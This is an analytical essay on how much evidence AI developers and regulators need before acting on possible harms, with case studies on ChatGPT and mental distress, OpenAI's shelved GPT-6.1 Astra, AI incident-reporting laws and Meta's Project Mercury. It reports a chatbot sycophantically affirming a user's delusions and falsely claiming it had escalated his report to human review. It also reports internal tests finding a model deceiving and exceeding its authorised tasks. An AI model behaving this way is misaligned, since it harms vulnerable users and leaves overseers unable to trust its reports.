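Counting well-known cases, such as rofecoxib as a missed harm and varenicline as a false alarm, is an unreliable way to work out which error regulators make more often. These cases are well known because somebody eventually ran a large trial. Suppose regulators issue 100 warnings, half of them false, and researchers run large trials on a random ten. The trials would expose about five false warnings. Anyone who counted only those reversals would conclude that 5% of warnings were false, when the true figure was 50%.

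Missed harms are even harder to count. If the FDA dismisses a real signal, no one will discover the mistake unless someone studies the drug again. To calculate a reliable error rate, researchers would have to investigate every signal from some period equally well, including the 91 on which the FDA took no action. In an editorial that Schneider quotes, Barbara Mintzes and Colleen Fuller ask regulators to publish the evidence behind all their decisions, "including decisions not to act", which would at least make such a study possible.

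Even a reliable error rate wouldn't show whether the FDA warns too readily, because a low threshold produces many false alarms even when it is the right one. Dhodapkar and colleagues' figures don't establish that only 30% of the label changes were right, but even if that were true, most of the changes could still have been worth making, provided they did little damage when they were wrong. The record is compatible with a low threshold for mitigations that do little damage, but it gives much less support to the assumption that warnings always fit that description.

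AI developers could check that assumption more easily than drug regulators can. Before showing a warning to everyone, a developer could show it to a randomly chosen group of users and see who stops using the chatbot. If those who leave are mainly people who were using it to get through a bad night, the warning has a serious drawback, and the developer would know within weeks rather than still be debating it twenty years later.

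## What have AI developers done when the evidence was thin?

There are few detailed records of how AI developers have acted on weak evidence. The fullest concerns ChatGPT users in mental distress and draws on OpenAI's own statements, journalism and lawsuits. The source of each claim matters because OpenAI and the people suing it have opposing interests in how careful the company appears.

### Early warnings about ChatGPT

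Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff were already worried about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, when they took a closer look at Replika, an app that used OpenAI's language model to run AI companions. Distraught users had written on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be able to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI seems to have acted on anecdotes and informal tests, though losing one customer probably cost it little.

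The warnings of March 2025 were about ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product. Altman passed a few colleagues emails from people who were delighted with it, so a count of complaints would have missed them. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a complaint made to the US Federal Trade Commission the same month, one of seven about delusions.

None of this could show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, but OpenAI could easily have investigated. On 21 March, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced a joint study with the MIT Media Lab of emotional use, and the two organisations released the classifiers they had built for it. OpenAI was not yet searching for distress, but it could have run those classifiers on a sample of recent conversations within days.

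Whether chatbots cause psychosis is still disputed. Psychiatrists told Time that the cases look like familiar vulnerabilities in a new setting, and that people with no diagnosis may have had unnoticed risk factors. That is a good reason to doubt that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, but it doesn't justify leaving users unprotected, because a chatbot that triggers a crisis in a vulnerable person has still harmed them. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most at risk were those prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population.

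### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs throughout. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) puts the exchange at more than 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. That is about 30 times the daily use of the heaviest user in the March 2025 trial, so the trial could show nothing about people like him. Brooks stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. His crisis came after OpenAI had rolled back the April update, so the rollback had not removed the danger.

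Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that when Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI, and later that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't escalate conversations this way. A more trusting user would have stopped there, and OpenAI would never have received the complaint.

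Brooks wrote to the support team as well, and said the experience had severely affected him psychologically. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about chatbots making things up. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone had read them.

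Adler then ran some of the March classifiers on the transcripts. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) quotes Adler as saying that the signs were there for anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools.

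Adler applied the classifiers to a conversation he already knew had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show how well the classifiers pick out dangerous conversations. For that, we would need to know how often they flag messages in ordinary conversations. If 40% of ChatGPT's messages to all users show unwavering agreement, 85% is about twice the normal rate, but if only 4% do, it is more than 20 times the normal rate.

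But OpenAI didn't need a very accurate classifier to find Brooks, since he had written in to say he was hurt. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they're supposed to check. Such a team could start with users who trigger the classifiers, talk to ChatGPT for most of the day and have complained of psychological harm, since there can't be many of them.

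An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why his reports had no effect. Adler's explanation is that the signal from the classifiers was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on live conversations at the time.

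### What OpenAI changed from August 2025

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI conceded that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The same day it began showing users a reminder to take a break during long sessions. Dismissing the reminder takes most people one click, so OpenAI needed hardly any evidence to introduce it, and the March emails would have been enough. Its benefit is doubtful, though, because a user who has delusions will probably press "Keep chatting", one of its two buttons.

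GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model later that month. Also in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), dated 26 August, admitted that the company's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. It added that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so ChatGPT showed replies that it should have blocked.

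OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) followed on 2 September. It promised parental controls within a month and said ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 3 October the company updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, and at the end of the month it published two sets of figures on how much the update had helped.

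| Type of conversation | Fall in poor responses since the August version of GPT-5 (OpenAI's estimate from live conversations) | Fall in poor responses since GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% |

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. In August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. They were rating deliberately difficult conversations, which may account for the gap. Still, anyone estimating how much of the harm the update removed should try both figures, not just the more flattering one. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes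 Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

Outside researchers also found an improvement. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. They thought GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, as they had in Brooks's case. Researchers in New York and London later simulated a user with delusions to test several chatbots. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user.

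All of this is evidence about what ChatGPT writes. Finding out whether fewer users had a crisis after October would require a different kind of study.

OpenAI has since added narrower mitigations. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched that May, that lets adults name someone whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier conversations. It reports that in internal tests these improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. It also tested for a downside in ordinary conversations, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

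The lawsuits have not yet established what caused the alleged harm. Seven families sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks sued in the same month as part of a group. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* notes that a court has since brought a number of the cases together in one California proceeding. This makes the cases easier to manage, but doesn't mean the court has accepted any of the allegations.

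OpenAI added a pop-up about five months after the March emails. That is hard to defend for a mitigation that almost nobody would mind, although it would be quick for a new default model. Looking at the conversations would have been even easier than adding the pop-up.

### Safety and usage figures

Some users complained to OpenAI that GPT-5, the safer model, was colder than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. Their sources were four employees who could read the company's internal messages. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

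In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI said that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning often does show this, but people also return to a chatbot they depend on, so a harmful change can look like progress towards the 5% goal.

In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again. Users got a choice of personalities, and OpenAI said adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also attributes the warmer tone to users who missed GPT-4o. Neither article reports that anyone removed a safeguard to meet the usage goal.

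Altman may have been right, but the evidence was thin. He posted about two weeks after the 3 October update, which is long enough to measure how ChatGPT replies to people in distress but too short to learn whether fewer of them are becoming dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues' trial was another reason for caution, because its warmer models left people more attached. If users can choose the friendlier personality, those who get it will include the people who are already most attached. Lifting a mitigation too early is the same mistake as never introducing it, so a developer should ask for similar evidence before deciding to do either.

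### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Many of the reported crises involved GPT-4o, which *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* calls the biggest source of the problem. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, but users protested, some of them feeling they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave in and promised to bring it back.

The protests show that withdrawing a model can hurt people who are attached to it, but not how many or how badly, because contented users rarely post about a change. If someone is distraught at losing a chatbot, the withdrawal has harmed them, but their distress also suggests that they depended on it. A developer that considers only the harm will keep a model because people can't do without it, while considering only the dependence will lead it to dismiss the objections of people the model was really helping.

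OpenAI reached a reasonable compromise, apparently without planning it. GPT-4o stayed available to people who wanted it, while ChatGPT began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Someone who preferred GPT-4o could therefore keep it for most purposes and get a more careful model in a crisis. Developers who had built products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface got about three months' notice that access would end on 16 February 2026.

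OpenAI also retired the model from ChatGPT that month. This was much less disruptive than it would have been in August, because most people had chosen to stop using it during the six months of overlap. But the 0.1% of users who still chose it each day were probably the most attached to it, and 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would be 800,000.

OpenAI could have given users notice and then removed GPT-4o from randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart. The next developer to withdraw a popular model would then know whether most users recover within a week or some still struggle months later.

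### Protections for teenagers

In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that alert parents if their children show signs of planning to harm themselves. In August 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections for people aged 13 to 17. *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports the experts' view that OpenAI had to prove it could be trusted before products like this were given the benefit of the doubt.

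The first test results came in October, in a Common Sense Media report that called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Robbie Torney, who runs the nonprofit's AI programmes, said OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect that the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, wouldn't act like the child's friend, and would help with learning instead of just doing the homework. He said it behaved much like the previous version on all three. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas, and Chakarian, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, highlights the missing alerts.

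Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, so it might be inclined to find fault. But a year earlier it had helped find that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, which makes its criticism more credible.

The tests show that the protections can fail, but not how often they fail for real teenagers or whether anyone has been harmed as a result. Some responses don't require that information. A single confirmed failure is enough to justify warning parents not to rely on the alerts alone, which OpenAI could do with little effort. Without that warning, an unreliable alert might be worse than none, because a parent who expects a message may take silence to mean their teenager is safe.

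Making the alerts more sensitive is harder because, although OpenAI would catch more teenagers in danger, it would also frighten more families with false alarms about a song lyric or a piece of homework, and some teenagers would stop confiding in anything that might report them. To choose a setting, the company needs to know how many alerts are false and how many emergencies the system misses, but tests with invented emergencies can measure only the misses.

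### Chatbots' answers about voting

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, including about one in three of Claude's, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

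Anthropic objected that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, since a test without the safeguards may reveal little about what ordinary users see. But whether it should delay a fix depends on how far the safeguards would have to reduce errors to make the fix unnecessary. Suppose a chatbot adds a link to the official election website whenever someone asks how to vote. The link causes 1 unit of harm to each person who asks, because it is a nuisance. A wrong answer causes 100 units of harm to a user it misleads, and the link prevents half of the people who would otherwise be misled from being misled. The link is worth adding if more than 2% of answers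 are wrong. Claude's measured error rate was about 33%, so adding the link would be a mistake only if the test had overstated the error rate by a factor of more than 16.

The result is less secure if many of the errors are trivial. If only one wrong answer in five would cause someone real trouble, the threshold rises to 10%. The link would still be worth adding at Claude's measured rate, but it would only about break even at ChatGPT's. If Claude's measured rate were exaggerated by a little more than three times, the link would no longer be worth adding for Claude.

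Anthropic could also settle most of the dispute quickly. It could ask the same questions on its own website and count the errors within a day, whereas finding out whether a chatbot makes people dependent takes longer. Nobody needs to prove that a voter missed a deadline, because a wrong date could obviously cause that. An analysis that arrives after the polls close also can't help anyone vote. A developer in this position should add the link first and dispute the method afterwards, as long as it does both.

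The objection also leaves out people who use products that other companies build on the developer interface. If the safeguards are inactive there, these people may get the worse answers. Microsoft's statement about Copilot shows that the company acted, but only repeating the test would show whether the answers improved.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks much bolder than any of these. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been due in October. It would have gone into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, and would have done more complex work with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI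 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

Nobody had been hurt, since nobody outside the company was using the model. But OpenAI had results from tests designed to find the fault, which were better evidence of bad behaviour than it had before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when it had only its testers' unease. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would keep the promise it made after that update, to stop a release if a few experienced people think a model feels wrong.

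Stopping a release also requires less evidence than withdrawing a model. In the invented example of the chatbot update, a rollback had a downside of 35 units and was better than the feature restriction only if the probability of harm was above 71%. If the developer had become suspicious before launch, holding the update back for two months might have had a downside of 5 units and prevented all 100 units of harm. The next-lowest downside was 1 unit, from launching with the changed prompt, which would have prevented 30 units of harm. Holding the update back adds 4 units of downside and prevents 70 more units of harm, so it is the better choice once the probability of harm passes about 6%.

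Holding back a new model differs from withdrawing a deployed one mainly because of the users. Before launch, they haven't built anything on the new model or become attached to it, and they can keep using the one they have. The developer can study the problem for as long as it likes without exposing them to it, and can still release the model if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Once the model is in use, it may harm users while the developer studies the problem, and it becomes harder to withdraw each week.

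Holding a model back still makes users wait longer for improvements, including any that would make the new model safer than the old one in other ways, and a competitor may release something worse in the meantime. In this case the wait was short, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). That same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

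It will be hard to find out whether the decision was a false alarm, because a model that nobody uses produces no complaints or injuries. OpenAI could partly answer the question by giving GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 the same simulated tasks and publishing how often each one deceived its user or went beyond what it was allowed to do.

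## What do AI laws and safety policies require on early evidence?

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's own standards. Several laws now also set standards of evidence for AI developers. Most specify when a developer must report a problem, and only a few specify when it must change or withdraw a model.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients. The European Commission's *Article 20* reproduces the rule on corrective action, which requires a company with "reason to consider" that its high-risk system breaks the Act to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is a fairly low standard of evidence for a demanding duty, but it applies to suspected breaches of the Act rather than suspected harm. Once the company becomes aware that the system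 also presents a risk, it must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a company to report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, as soon as it has established a causal link with its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If somebody has died, the company must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

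The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a serious psychological illness as serious harm if it stops someone from carrying out significant life activities. Its explanation of causation is clumsily worded, but the draft seems to treat a causal link as reasonably likely if the harm would probably not have happened without the incident.

A test like that works badly for harms that are common even without the model. Suppose 1,000 users would have had a mental health crisis without the model, and the model causes 500 more. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, each of the 1,500 crises has a one in three chance of having been caused by the model. No single case meets the "more likely than not" standard, so the company would have nothing to report, even if it knew about all 500 extra crises. The rule for deaths avoids most of this problem because suspicion is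 enough to require a report.

After a report, the company must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days. The company must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The draft guidance counts configuration changes, which might include a new system prompt, as possible alterations. Informing the authorities needn't delay an urgent fix much, since the company doesn't have to wait for their permission.

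An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed some of these duties (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duty to take corrective action now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*).

Lawyers' summaries differ on whether the reporting duty was also delayed. Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the duty has applied since August 2026. It may have had little effect so far, because the law also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

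The most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, are subject to a separate reporting duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives deadlines of 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health and ten days for a death, where reasonable suspicion of a link to the model is enough.

It isn't settled which incidents companies must report under the EU AI Act. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI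 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights. The fourth can occur before any injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

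New York's RAISE Act sets a lower standard of evidence than California's law. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it learns facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). An earlier version of New York's bill would also have covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

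Another California law, SB 243, requires a mitigation without evidence that a particular product is harmful. As enacted in 2025, it bars companies from offering companion chatbots, which are built to meet social needs, unless they have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. In effect, legislators judged the risk high enough, and the mitigation mild enough, to require it for every companion chatbot.

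The US Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers ordinary consumer goods, has a broader trigger than any of these. A manufacturer must report immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Under the regulations, "immediately" means within 24 hours, but a company that is unsure normally has up to ten working days to investigate. The company can deny in its report that the product is defective. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it with physical goods in mind.

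| Rule | Trigger | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to consider that a high-risk system breaks the Act | Mitigation, immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A reasonably likely causal link with a serious incident, or a suspected link with a death | Report within 15 or 10 days, then investigation and corrective action |
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days |
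| New York RAISE Act | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Report within 72 hours |
| California SB 243 | A user's suicidal thoughts | Mitigation, by referral to a crisis service |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of hazard | Report, normally within 24 hours |

A chatbot that gradually made its users emotionally dependent would probably not trigger either state law on advanced models, because the incidents those laws cover involve deaths, physical injuries or potential catastrophes. The consumer-product standard would suit this harm much better if it applied, because a worrying but flawed study could reasonably support the conclusion that the model is hazardous long before the developer could attribute anyone's illness to the model.

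### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Developers' safety policies mostly base their triggers on what a model can do instead of what it has done. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. One threshold in the 2025 version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

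In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not show that Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, a model could launch with ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stronger ones.

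The added protections had fairly small downsides. New classifiers blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons, though they also blocked some legitimate questions. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. The classifiers needed moderate extra computing. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model's weights. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

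A policy that required demonstrated harm would have left Opus 4 without these protections until someone had used it, or at least tried to use it, in an attack. Suppose the classifiers have a downside of 1 unit, an attack would cause 10,000 units of harm, and the classifiers would prevent half of that harm. Using them is then justified if the probability of an attack is above 0.02%. No test of a capable model could credibly show that the probability is lower than that, so a rule of acting whenever the danger can't be ruled out is approximately right.

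Acting whenever danger can't be ruled out is a bad approximation for steps with larger downsides. If withholding the model had a downside of 1,000 units and prevented all of the harm, it would be better than the classifiers only if the probability that the model was dangerous was above about 20%. By this calculation, a developer that withheld every model whose danger it couldn't rule out would act far too readily, although a larger harm would lower the threshold.

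In July 2025, OpenAI reasoned much as Anthropic had. According to the ChatGPT agent system card, the company treated the product as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Ruling out a danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said the assessment was more subjective than it would like, and it rewrote its safety policy two weeks later.

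Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps capability thresholds but recommends that all leading developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model crosses one. For the basic weapons threshold, the argument would be that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, just as drug regulators put it on the manufacturer before a medicine goes on sale.

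Anthropic no longer commits to meeting this standard regardless of what its competitors do. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. But it argues that if one careful company paused while the rest continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors being honest about such constraints over keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

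Anthropic remains free to pause in circumstances that the policy doesn't list. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A voluntary pause can be just as protective as one the policy requires, but outsiders can't predict what evidence would lead to another or check whether the company should have paused earlier.

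The policy also covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage rules and its research on social effects. It does not specify, for example, how much evidence of emotional dependence would require changing a chatbot.

### Adverse event reports for AI

Laws about critical incidents will rarely reveal milder harms that affect many people. Some proposals would therefore copy the system through which doctors and patients report problems with medicines. In June 2025, a working group convened by California's governor recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The same year, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory. The European Commission's draft guidance is meant to be compatible with it.

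A report of suspected harm from an AI model is harder to complete than one about a drug because the facts are spread among people who rarely talk to each other. A doctor may treat someone for delusions without ever seeing their conversations with the model, while the developer has those conversations but may not learn that the user went to hospital.

| What a report needs | Who usually knows |
| --- | --- |
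| Exact model version, system prompt and settings | The developer |
| The conversation, including the weeks before the crisis | The user and the developer |
| Hours of use over that period | The developer |
| The diagnosis, and the person's earlier health | The doctor |
| Other possible causes, such as drugs, lost sleep or bereavement | The user, the family and the doctor |
| What happened after the person stopped using the chatbot | The user and the doctor |

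The simplest solution would be to give each case a number. The user or doctor would file a short report under that number, and with the user's consent the developer would have to add its half. The system would also need to accept reports without a transcript, because a person in crisis may have deleted it, and many people won't want strangers to read it.

Developers would also have to publish how many people used each version and for how long, so that others could calculate rates. Even then, the reports would mostly produce signals, and their main value would be to show people where to look, including people who don't work for the developer.

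### The incentive not to look

Each of these triggers depends on what a company knows, so a company can avoid many of them by knowing less. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a toxic product normally have to prove that it can cause their kind of illness, and they usually can't if nobody has studied it. A manufacturer that tests for long-term harm therefore pays for research that may, in legal terms, mainly help the people suing it.

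The chatbot example shows how strong this incentive can be. The study had a 24% chance of a positive result and was worth only about 0.5 units to a developer that counted a fifth of the harm. If a positive result also led to lawsuits, bad publicity or compulsory measures, and the company's losses from these exceeded about 2 units, it would be better off without the study, even if the study were free. Those losses would need to be only about a tenth of the 20 units of harm that the company counts.

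Stricter reporting laws can give companies more reason not to look for harm. If a law imposes an expensive duty on companies that find harm, but none on companies that never study it, it rewards not looking. The consumer-product rules partly address this by holding a company to what a reasonable firm would know if it took due care. That works well when a company has left complaints unread, but less well when nobody has run a trial.

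### Meta's Project Mercury

The best-known recent dispute over this incentive is about social media. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Meta documents that US school districts quoted in a lawsuit. According to these documents, Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook in 2020. Those who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and declared internally that negative media coverage had tainted the findings. One employee disagreed, writing that the study did show "causal impact on social comparison".

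Meta says it ended the project, known as Mercury, because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). LegalReader quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, where people feel better because they expected to, and that it failed.

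That objection is reasonable, since people know whether they have stopped using Facebook and many have read that it is bad for them. But expectation effects weaken a result without making it worthless, as does the flaw in the invented chatbot study.

Meta could have addressed the objection with a better study, either by asking people beforehand what they expected or by randomly changing a feature that users wouldn't notice. Facebook did something similar in 2012, when it altered the emotional content of about 689,000 people's feeds for a week. The published results caused an outcry in 2014, mostly because nobody had properly asked those people for consent. Companies may have learned from this that publishing an experiment is riskier than making the same change without studying it.

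Outside researchers found an effect in the same direction as Mercury's. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and found a small improvement in wellbeing (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Their participants also knew they had left, so the study doesn't fully answer Stone's objection, but it makes it less likely that Mercury's result came only from a bad pilot.

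In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had contributed to a young woman's mental health problems. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. Neither verdict settles whether Mercury's method was sound or why Meta stopped it. Civil juries decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the Los Angeles verdict about one young woman does not estimate the effect on users in general.

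The cases show that a company can't rely on leaving a study unfinished to protect itself, since its internal messages can reach a court years later. A cautious company could respond by doing more research, but unfortunately it could also respond by writing less down.

### Making ignorance less attractive

Wagner proposed that a manufacturer that had not done basic safety research should have to disprove causation, instead of the injured person having to prove it. This would give companies a reason to do the research rather than avoid it. But it is hard to decide what counts as basic research for a product that changes every few weeks, and a company that could be liable for every mental health crisis among its users might exclude anyone who seemed vulnerable.

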